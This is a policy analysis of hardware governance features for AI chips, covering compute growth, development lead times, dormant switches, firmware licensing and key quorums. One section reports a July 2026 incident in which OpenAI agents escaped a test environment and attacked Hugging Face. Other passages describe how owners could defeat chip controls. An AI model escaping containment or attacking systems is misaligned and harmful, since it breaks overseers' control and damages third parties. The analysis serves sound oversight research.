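Petrie and Aarne cite a growth rate of 2.3 times a year for Nvidia's installed computing power. Newer measurements are slightly higher. One of Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, dated 18 November 2026, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. In October, Epoch AI calculated that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. The two Epoch AI figures are consistent, because if sales grow at a steady rate, installed capacity eventually grows at that rate too.

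| Years after every new chip has the feature | Old chips' share if *g* = 1.5 | Old chips' share if *g* = 2.3 | Old chips' share if *g* = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 43% | 38% |
| 2 | 44% | 19% | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | 20% | 4% | 2% |

At the latest rate, chips with the feature would provide half of all AI computing power after about nine months and 90% after about two years and five months. After the four years that Ansari allows, the old chips would provide about 2%. His figure is therefore reasonable for near-complete coverage, but too long for a government that only needs the feature in most of the world's computing power.

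The first column of percentages shows what would happen if growth slowed sharply. Epoch saw signs of a further slowdown in sales, though these were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived in quantity. If the total grew 1.5 times a year, old chips would still make up a fifth of it after four years. How fast old chips were retired would then matter much more, as it does with PCs. A treaty restricting chip production would have the same effect, so it would be better to have the feature in new chips before limiting production.

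New chip generations take over sales quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, brought in most of its AI revenue, while the H100 brought in less than 10%. Among other suppliers' chips, Google's TPUs, which Broadcom ships, added computing power equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI.

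A rule that missed some suppliers would leave a gap that growth could not close. If only a fraction *c* of new computing power carries the feature, the share without it is

$$\frac{1}{g^t} + (1-c)\left(1 - \frac{1}{g^t}\right)$$

With *c* at 80% and *g* at 2.6, the share without the feature is 32% after two years and 22% after four. It never falls below 20%, however long the government waits. After the first two years, getting the remaining chipmakers to add the feature would do more than waiting for old chips to disappear.

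Growth also makes delay a bigger problem. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the pool of chips without governance features grows for as long as development takes. That pool was already large in January 2026, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At the latest growth rate, it would grow 6.8-fold in two more years, to about 100 million. Once the feature arrived, the old chips' share would shrink as fast as in the table, but there would be far more of them to find.

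### When a few old chips are enough

In four years, even at a 2% share, today's 15 million H100-equivalents could still train the same models as they can now, and probably better ones.

How much the old chips matter depends on the rule. A national regulator who wants to supervise the most powerful models can concentrate on the largest data centres, where new chips arrive faster than elsewhere. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates, from only ten past observations, that the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre grows 3.3 times a year. If the computing power that matters to the regulator grew at that rate, the old chips would make up less than 1% of it after four years.

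The regulator also has few owners to deal with. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies keep records and employ people who might report a violation. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheated domestically to confine the secret to a few trusted employees and tamper with only a few chips, which it could report as lost. Inspectors could use ordinary audits to address much of the remaining risk of cheating on older chips.

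A treaty between rival states has to account for governments that may deliberately hide chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s and that power use would be a poor way to find it. Such a cluster needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

Such a cluster has only about one three-thousandth of the world's total of 15 million. But an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieved a third of that, 5,000 H100s would reach Scher and colleagues' ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOPs in about a week and the European AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ in about ten weeks.

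Better algorithms make the old chips a bigger problem over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training result that takes 405,000 H100s today would take only 5,000 after four years. The old chips' share of the world's computing power would have fallen to 2% by then, but each chip could do 81 times as much towards a given level of capability. For a treaty meant to keep anyone from reaching a fixed level, the gain per chip matters more than the falling share.

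Many hidden chips would wear out if, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, chips have a three-year working life. But that figure assumes ordinary commercial use, and a government that wanted 5,000 working chips could store more and use the rest as spares. Commercial owners also don't necessarily destroy the chips they retire. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, so a new chip would do the same work as a four-year-old one with less than a sixth of the electricity. Owners who pay for their power will want to sell the old chips, and a buyer who wants secrecy may accept the higher electricity bill.

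A feature introduced in the next generation of chips would do nothing about the chips that are already missing from official records. Malaysia reported exporting $0.6 billion of servers to China in 2024 and 2025, but China reported importing $3.8 billion of them from Malaysia. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $30,000 per H100, $3 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, or fewer after paying for the rest of the servers.

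Governments could replace the old chips instead of waiting for them to wear out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the latest growth rate, chipmakers would need about nine months to produce as much computing power as the world already has, so replacing every chip is physically possible within about a year. Replacement could start only after chips with the feature were in production, and it would use up all the new chips that companies had expected to add to their fleets.

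Replacement would also cover only the chips that governments could find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips now, from the factory onwards and including resales of H100s, rather than looking for data centres. It suggests tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and small companies that move their chips into large shared facilities. These measures need no new circuits, but they become harder as more chips are sold.

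## How much warning there would be, and what could arrive in time

A government that waits for a crisis can use only the tools that engineers deliver during the warning time. This runs from the first widely accepted sign that governments need a feature to the moment the feature must work. If a feature has a lead time of *L* years, the warning lasts *W* years, and engineers started *A* years before the sign appeared, the feature arrives in time when

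$$A + W \ge L$$

According to the figures Ansari uses, new circuits take at least five and a half years to develop and spread. Engineers could wait for a warning sign if it came ten years before the circuits were needed, but if it came only three months before, they would have to start more than five years before the sign.

### Accidents, negotiations and sudden jumps

A visible accident would probably give the least warning. In Liron Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, describe a scenario in which a rogue AI cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and two million die. They expect President Trump to deal directly with Xi Jinping afterwards, because a treaty would need the Senate's approval. Trump would have to verify that China had stopped, and they say the technology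 to do that with confidence does not exist today. Governments might have only weeks of warning, unless they had treated smaller accidents as warnings.

A negotiated pause can give years of notice, since governments choose when its rules take effect. Some advocates of a pause also want the agreement to provide warning time if someone cheats. Their model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. An AI version would cap capabilities and chip stocks so that a cheater would need two or three years to reach a dangerous level. Its advocates want that much time because recursive self-improvement could make the last steps the fastest. Two years would be enough to produce the first chips with new circuits if chipmakers met the shorter development estimates. But developers might have to destroy some of their best existing models to create that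 delay, which would make the agreement much harder to reach.

A fast jump in capability may be visible only to the company that makes it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fears that humanity could lose control of its future within three to 12 months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. If he is right, the warning period has already begun, though many people don't accept this.

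### Disputes use up the warning

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier AI systems, investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The public could therefore read this estimate only about 13 months after the faster progress began, although nobody could have measured the change reliably in the first few weeks.

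In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the August report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was probably too high, but it also considered a figure above two plausible.

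Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but legislators must then rely on METR's judgement to decide whether the danger is real.

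In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He relies mainly on workplace data from OpenAI and Google. In an update to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. These figures can support either alarm or scepticism, because the overall success rate doubled in seven months but the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

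A meter in every chip would not have resolved this dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so a regulator who watched only the size of training runs would have seen nothing unusual. A regulator who also metered the computing power used to run AI agents might have learned more, but only if they could tell research from ordinary customer use.

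Political leaders can also see a warning sign and reject the proposed response. The Indian Express reports that Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with calls to slow down. By contrast, 64% of American adults in an October poll thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it too slow (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

### The response to the July 2026 attack

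In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. The firm calls the incident the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

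OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from August 2026, covers the first days. Axios reported the later training pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and the talks with China in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Associated Press covered the White House accord in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

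| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since the attack began | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | 11 July | 0 | |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 5 | |
| OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 | |
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 18 August | 38 | The company's own decision |
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development | 12 September | 63 | Outside evaluators working inside companies |
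| US announces an AI dialogue with China | 25 September | 76 | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents |
| White House accord | 29 September | 80 | Internal controls and outside review |

None of these responses, as reported, used a governance feature in a chip. Mowshowitz's *AI #188* says the accord let the laboratories meet and agree on safety standards and urged them to bring in embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access, as Amodei had proposed.

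We learn little from the episode about how a government would restrain an unwilling developer, because a company that chooses to stop doesn't need a licence system to force it. People who would wait for a crisis could still cite the episode as support, since companies and governments used what they already had. Chip features would also have helped little against the attack. The agents escaped during a test that OpenAI was running, so a location check would have found nothing wrong. An offline licence would have let chips keep running until they had used up their allowance, and the attack was over in three days.

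OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents were responsible for the attack, and another 29 passed before it announced the training pause. Even then, the companies could not simply agree to slow down together. Holland & Knight warns that such an agreement could breach American antitrust law, because competitors would be restricting output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. The firm suggests involving the government and perhaps passing new legislation, both of which take time. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published after the accord, notes that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. If the attack was the first sign, the next eighty days passed without a binding limit on training that a chip feature could have enforced.

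### Setting lead times against forecasts

If chipmakers started work in December 2026, CNAS's range of 18 months to four years for development would put the first chips with new circuits between mid-2028 and late 2030. If those chips then took four years to spread, coverage would be wide between mid-2032 and late 2034. Rapid growth in the number of new chips could bring most of the world's computing power under the rules sooner, but it would not make the first chips arrive earlier.

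The AI Futures Project has the shortest timelines of the prominent forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

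These forecasts have moved a long way in a short time. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, is an easier milestone. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had barely changed. Lifland and colleagues then calculated from METR's November report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times. Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, a three-year shift within three months. Three years is twice CNAS's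 shortest estimate for developing a chip feature.

A government should therefore be wary of building a hardware schedule around any one of these medians. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and most rest on data from Anthropic alone. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

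OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had already built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days, and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher that works under human supervision. The target shows what one of the best-funded developers is trying to do, but it isn't a forecast.

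At the other end, the Forecasting Research Institute reported an expert median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This explains part of the gap from the AI Futures Project's forecast, because AI could automate AI research long before it outperformed lawyers and accountants. The institute also surveyed its experts in April and May, before the Hugging Face attack and METR's report.

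| Forecast or target | Date | First chips (mid-2028 to late 2030) | Wide spread (mid-2032 to late 2034) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Too late | Too late |
| OpenAI, automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Too late by at least three months | Too late |
| Lifland's earlier median, superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | Possibly in time | Too late |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI | 2050 | In time | In time by more than 15 years |

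If either of the first two dates is right, new chips will arrive too late for the first crisis even if chipmakers start now. The gap is wider than the table shows, because a feature meant to prevent the development of a superhuman AI researcher has to work before one exists. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause now, followed by an international agreement.

The 2050 median gives little reason to hurry either. Chipmakers could start in 2042 and still finish in time on the slowest of these estimates, unless chip manufacturing had by then spread so widely that governments had lost the power to demand the features. The possibility of a sudden crisis in the 2030s does give a reason to hurry, because starting a year later makes every date in the table's headings a year later. The expected loss from that delay is roughly the chance that the crisis falls within the extra year, multiplied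 by what the feature would have been worth. If development went as fast as CNAS thinks possible, and someone saw a 4% chance of a sudden crisis between mid-2032 and mid-2033, the expected loss from waiting until December 2027 would be 4% of the feature's value.

### What could arrive sooner

Some substitutes need no new AI chip, and even the quickest of them gives weaker assurance than circuits designed for the purpose.

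| Substitute | Time needed | Working version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check or attestation in firmware | About six months, if the Chip Security Act's deadline is realistic | Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software | Owner may refuse the update or extract the key |
| Meter or off-switch in firmware | No published estimate | None in public | Owner may control the interfaces that report the count |
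| Monitor attached to a server or network link | Three to eight years if tamper-evident | Early FlexHEG prototype from 2024 | Owner may detach or bypass it |
| Declared chip inventory | Probably weeks for the largest owners, longer for the rest | Companies' own asset records | Hidden chips, and no information about use |
| New circuits designed with AI's help | No published estimate | None for governance features | Factory and testing time remain |

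AI could speed up firmware development. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research expects that by the end of 2026 AI systems will be able to complete software tasks that would take a person years or even decades with a 50% success rate, but only tasks of hours or days with a 90% success rate. The longer estimate applies only to tasks that need little original thinking and have results that are easy and cheap to check. Ordinary firmware might meet these conditions, since a test can show whether a location check replies correctly. Security is harder to check, because a test that finds no weakness doesn't prove that a hostile state will find none.

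Firmware also depends on the cryptography already in the chip, which may need replacing. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that American security agencies and eight large technology companies have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. They were responding to recent cryptographic advances whose details were still unclear when he wrote. If those advances weakened the signatures in today's chips, an attacker could forge attestations or licences, and an update could not replace a key the maker had permanently built in. Chips with new circuits would have the same problem if engineers froze the design before choosing a newer scheme.

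A monitor outside the chip avoids that dependence and can use fresh keys. On a network link, it would measure the traffic between racks, and low traffic would suggest that the owner was running finished models or small jobs instead of a large conventional training run. But the owner could move traffic to a cable without a monitor, so inspectors would have to map the cables and recheck them. The estimate of three to eight years is for tamper-evident hardware. If inspectors were permanently on site, a crude monitor might be enough. Engineers could probably adapt ordinary network equipment for this much sooner, though a rival government would still want to examine the equipment.

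Of the methods in the table, an inventory of chips needs the least engineering. Scher and colleagues would locate existing chips by combining mandatory reports and supply-chain records with intelligence gathering, power monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power could declare their chips quickly from records they already keep. The remaining chips would take longer to locate, and smuggled ones would go undeclared. An inventory doesn't show what a chip is doing, but all the other methods depend on knowing where the chips are. Governments could start one now without choosing which feature to build into chips or predicting when it will be needed.

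AI-assisted chip design is the least certain of these options. An AI that could cut years from the design of a secure chip would probably be close to the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have in 2028, so the danger that the chip's security feature was meant to contain might already exist by the time AI could help design it. Governments would also have to decide whether to trust a feature designed by the kind of system it was meant to control.

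### Hardware for a second agreement

New circuits that arrive too late for the first crisis could still be useful in an agreement that replaces the emergency one. If chipmakers started in December 2026 and governments reached a crude interim deal in October 2027, the first chips with new circuits would appear between eight months and a little over three years into the deal. If chipmakers waited until the deal was signed, the chips would arrive ten months later, and owners would face ten more months of intrusive inspections or idle data centres. A crash programme might recover some of that time, but the extra money would also speed up work that had started earlier.

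One recent proposal depends almost entirely on hardware that would come later. In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a plan for what they call a hardwired pause, which some of them describe in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Factories would switch from chips that can train new frontier models to inference-only chips, which run finished models quickly but are impractical for training. Some of these chips could have one approved model built permanently into their circuits. Such model-specific chips already exist, but they make little commercial sense while better models keep replacing the old ones, a problem that a pause on new models would remove.

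As inference-only chips became plentiful, owners would retire the older training-capable ones. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They argue that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond today's frontier, and would have to disguise this as ordinary work. Preventing that is a much looser standard than the thresholds in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which a few thousand hidden H100s could reach within weeks. Inference-only chips would therefore work better for an agreement that froze the frontier roughly where it is than for one that banned most large training runs.

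Hardware that misses the start of the first agreement is useful only if that agreement lasts until the hardware is ready. If Lifland's three to 12 months is right, there would be no second agreement to equip. If the crisis moved more slowly, or the first deal held, governments would want the tools that had come too late before. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws a similar lesson from nuclear arms control and recommends preparing the technical work even when the political opportunity seems unlikely. It also proposes an exchange between verification experts, which could begin before any chip is ready. For the next two years, scarce specialists are probably better used on inventories and firmware checks, which could sustain an interim deal until better chips exist.

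## Shipping chips with features switched off

Chipmakers could ship chips with a dormant feature, which is built into the hardware but does nothing until someone with authority activates it. This would let them finish the slow work of designing circuits and replacing old chips before a crisis, so that governments would then only have to send a message to the chips. But the feature would have to work the first time, possibly on chips whose owners do not want it to.

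### How a chip turns a feature on

Intel's On Demand programme kept some functions of its Xeon server processors switched off until customers paid to activate them. A governance feature would ship switched off and be activated later in much the same way.

Intel builds the circuits into the processor and gives each processor an identity number. The Linux kernel documentation (2022) describes how a customer activates a function. The customer's computer first writes a certificate into protected memory in the processor, which uses it to check that later messages are genuine. The computer then writes the activation message. The processor's hardware checks the message against the certificate and, if the message is valid, changes the processor's configuration. The customer has to shut the machine down and restart it before the function is fully available.

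For a governance feature, the key that checks the message would have to be in the chip when it left the factory, or a key installed at the factory would have to authenticate it. Otherwise, an owner could install their own key and sign their own messages.

The processor can also report its state through two records, one of its current licences and one of how long each paid function has been in use (Intel, 2022). It can sign a short fingerprint of each record, so a remote party can tell if anyone has altered it. The usage record counts in one-second steps by default, alongside a master counter of powered-up time that only goes up. This is a simple form of metering, though it measures time rather than computation.

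Whether anyone can turn a feature off again depends on where the chip stores its on-or-off state.

| Where the chip stores the state | Can the feature go back to off? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fuse that burns on activation | No | A mistaken activation is permanent |
| Protected memory | Yes, with another signed message | Owner might restore the old contents unless a counter shows they are out of date |
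| Signed firmware | Yes, with another firmware version | Owner might refuse the version that activates the feature |

A fuse that permanently switches the feature on would suit governments that fear a rival will quietly switch it off again, but the chips would still need licences after the treaty ended. A designer could also include a second fuse that permanently disables the feature. A government that burned this fuse in front of inspectors would give buyers much better assurance than a promise to leave the feature off.

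### What firmware can add later

Chipmakers can add much of a governance feature after the chip ships. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that a firmware update might add a minimal form of offline licensing to existing AI chips within a year, if the chips had three fairly common hardware features. The chip must run only firmware signed by its maker, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Without the block on older versions, an owner could reinstall firmware from before the licence check was added.

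Firmware can change a chip's rules after the chip ships, but it cannot add a tamper-resistant counter, a sealed enclosure, or a secret key that the factory never burned in. It also cannot stop a chip unless a circuit already lets the security processor slow or block the rest of the chip. Without that circuit, a firmware feature can only report information.

Today's chips have some of the hardware that governance features need, such as the H100's burned-in keys and resettable performance counters, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence relies on keys that were already in the chips. Petrie and Aarne add that AI chips often have reprogrammable processors on the same piece of silicon as the main circuits, probably for management, security and data processing. These processors suit governance functions because they have direct access to the chip's state and are harder to tamper with than a separate part.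 Governance code could also run on network cards. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 is programmable, has its own encryption circuits and handles 800 gigabits a second, and Amazon already uses network cards to isolate its cloud customers from one another.

A chipmaker could therefore prepare without finishing any particular feature. It could reserve memory for extra keys, build a tamper-resistant counter and leave room for more code on the security processor. These parts would not restrict anyone by themselves, and they would remove some obstacles that a later firmware update could not get around.

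Even this preparation has a commercial cost. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that stronger security on the AI chip might mean delaying the whole chip, replacing it or changing its supply chain, which is one reason to put verification into separate hardware.

### Petrie's embedded blocks

Petrie's off-switch for future chips, by contrast, must be built into the circuits from the start. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each of the thousands of security blocks takes over a simple but essential operation, such as part of an addition or sending data left or right.

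Each block also needs its own licence. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. It adds to its allowance of operations only when it receives a licence signed for that number.

The random number prevents reuse, as a serial number does in simpler licensing designs. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block were renewed twice a day for five years, the chance that a new number matched any earlier one would be about 10⁻²⁵.

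The blocks are small because each needs little besides a circuit for checking signatures. Engineers have built such circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random-number generator needs as few as 70. Even 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100, but fitting so many between the other circuits could complicate the chip's layout.

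Ansari worries that blocks this small could not protect their secrets. This seems to matter little for the main version of the design, because each block stores only a public key and an attacker gains nothing by reading it. It matters more for the backup blocks that Petrie suggests in case quantum computers break the public-key signatures, since some of these store secret keys. Ansari also notes that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie relies instead on the number of blocks, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic they control. His main goal is to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and he treats stopping an openly hostile state as a more ambitious goal.

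Petrie's design, however, is active from the start. The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on, so every owner would need licences from the first day, even if the government wanted to restrict nobody. Petrie chose this because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

A dormant version would bring that problem back, because somebody would have to get an "on" message to the chip. Engineers could add a state in which each block ignored its allowance until activation, but an owner who expected restrictions could stop the message from reaching the chip. A dormant off-switch would therefore work on chips owned by a law-abiding cloud company, but probably not on smuggled chips.

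A government could instead ship the blocks active and give everyone generous licences. Smuggled chips would then stop working when their licences ran out, but honest owners would depend on the licensing authority from the start, so few buyers would regard the feature as switched off.

### What happened to earlier switches

In early 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because cryptocurrency miners wanted the same ones. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that Nvidia would limit its new RTX 3060 to about half speed when mining Ethereum. The card's driver, the software a computer uses to control it, would recognise the mining calculation and slow it. Notebookcheck reported Nvidia's claim that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

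The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. Within three weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lacked part of the card's limit on Ethereum mining. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and the company could not stop people from copying it (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). A later driver restored the limit, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. Outside developers also defeated the limit on some cards. In October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using mining, Nvidia removed the limit without mentioning it in the release notes, TechPowerUp reported.

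Nvidia's limit was active from the day the card went on sale, and the company said it would not slow cards that customers already owned. Activating a dormant feature would mean slowing chips that customers already owned. The accident also shows that a signature proves who approved a piece of software, but not that the software contains what it should. An unrestricted RTX 3060 earned a miner only about $5 a day. A state that wanted to train a frontier model would have much more reason than a miner to look for a mistake.

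Intel's programme ended for commercial reasons, as far as outsiders can tell. Linux received its driver in 2022, and Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* reported that support for usage-based charging followed in the next few versions. Customers could pay once for permanent activation or pay as they used a function. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* describes the main complaint, that the circuits were inside processors customers had already bought. Intel archived the project's public software on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and seems to have abandoned it.

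Customers disliked On Demand even though activation gave them something they wanted, and so a reason to install the certificate, send the message and restart the machine. Activating a meter or an off-switch would give the owner nothing and might take something away, so Intel's experience shows only that these steps are practical when the owner cooperates.

The third precedent is an emergency switch that nobody is known to have used. ASML can remotely disable the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print advanced chips, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried on 21 May 2024. The sources said ASML reassured officials that it could do this when the Dutch government asked what would happen if China invaded Taiwan, and that it could force the shutdown as part of its regular servicing and updates. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to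 comment, and no public test shows whether the shutdown would work on a machine that an invader had disconnected.

A shutdown might not be necessary, since the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. A stolen AI chip, by contrast, can run for years without help from its maker. PauseAI, a group campaigning for an international ban on creating superintelligence, cites the ASML switches in *Building the Pause Button* as evidence that the pause button already exists "in some important ways". That is true of chip production, but disabling the machines would not affect chips that had already left the factory.

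Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, describes a dispute in 2026 over whether one of the company's machines had reached China despite export controls. ASML said that 314 machines were in use, that none was in China, and that it automatically detects any loss of connection. Senior American officials remained sceptical, although they did not claim to have proof. If American officials doubt what a company from an allied country says about a few hundred bus-sized machines, the Chinese government will probably doubt an American company's account of millions of chips.

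### Testing a feature that is off

A function that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Firmware changes around it, engineers who understood it leave, and the memory it needs may fill up with other data. Even On Demand, a commercial product, could fail. Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* lists a processor with too little memory left for an activation and internal errors that the customer has to report to Lenovo. In a crisis, thousands of data centres might run into such errors on the same day.

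Governments and chipmakers could find many of these faults through drills. They would activate the feature on some chips in a willing data centre, check that it worked, then switch it off and check that normal service returned. If 1,000 randomly chosen chips all passed, the failure rate would probably be below about 0.3% (the 95% confidence limit), which would still allow up to about 3,000 failures in a fleet of a million chips. Engineers would also have to repeat the drill after each major firmware update. If the feature works by burning a fuse, each drill would use up the chips tested.

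Drills with willing owners do not show what happens when an owner resists, so chipmakers would have to pay independent laboratories to attack the feature, ideally before the chips went on sale. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that faults in the security blocks could stop legitimate work, which is a reason to test them on ordinary workloads even while the feature is off.

Buyers, by contrast, need evidence that the feature is off and that nobody can switch it on without their knowledge. A signed status report like Intel's would help, but the company they distrust might have designed the part that signs it. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about functions it denied having, and a chipmaker that admitted to a dormant one could expect harder questions.

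The chipmaker could at least tell buyers what to check by publishing how activation works, which keys the chip accepts and what a buyer would see if somebody used them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that auditors also take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare images of their circuits with the approved design. If 1% of chips contained a secret change, auditors would need to examine 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $9 million. Imaging billions of transistors would probably cost more, and chipmakers would have to show the auditors layouts they normally keep secret.

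A rival government in a treaty would instead want proof that the feature can be switched on. It might suspect that the other side's chips contain a way around the limit, or that the demonstration used specially prepared chips. Joint drills would help if each side could choose the other's test chips at random, but a successful drill would also remind foreign buyers that the switch works. Reporting features should be easier to ship switched off, because a public test of a location check would worry buyers much less than a public test of a shutdown.

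### Who holds the activation key

Anyone who can sign a message that the chip will accept can activate a feature. PauseAI proposes that one authority issue the licences and manage the keys. That authority could act quickly in an emergency, but every owner would depend on it, and a thief would only have to steal the keys from one place. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to use the keys.

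Activating a feature and renewing licences afterwards call for different numbers of signatures. Suppose five governments each hold one key. If activation needs four signatures, three governments cannot impose it on the other two. But if renewal also needs four, any two governments can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Designers could require four signatures to activate the feature and only two to renew a licence, so that the chips would keep running unless four governments refused. However, two friendly governments could then keep licensing each other's chips in breach of the treaty.

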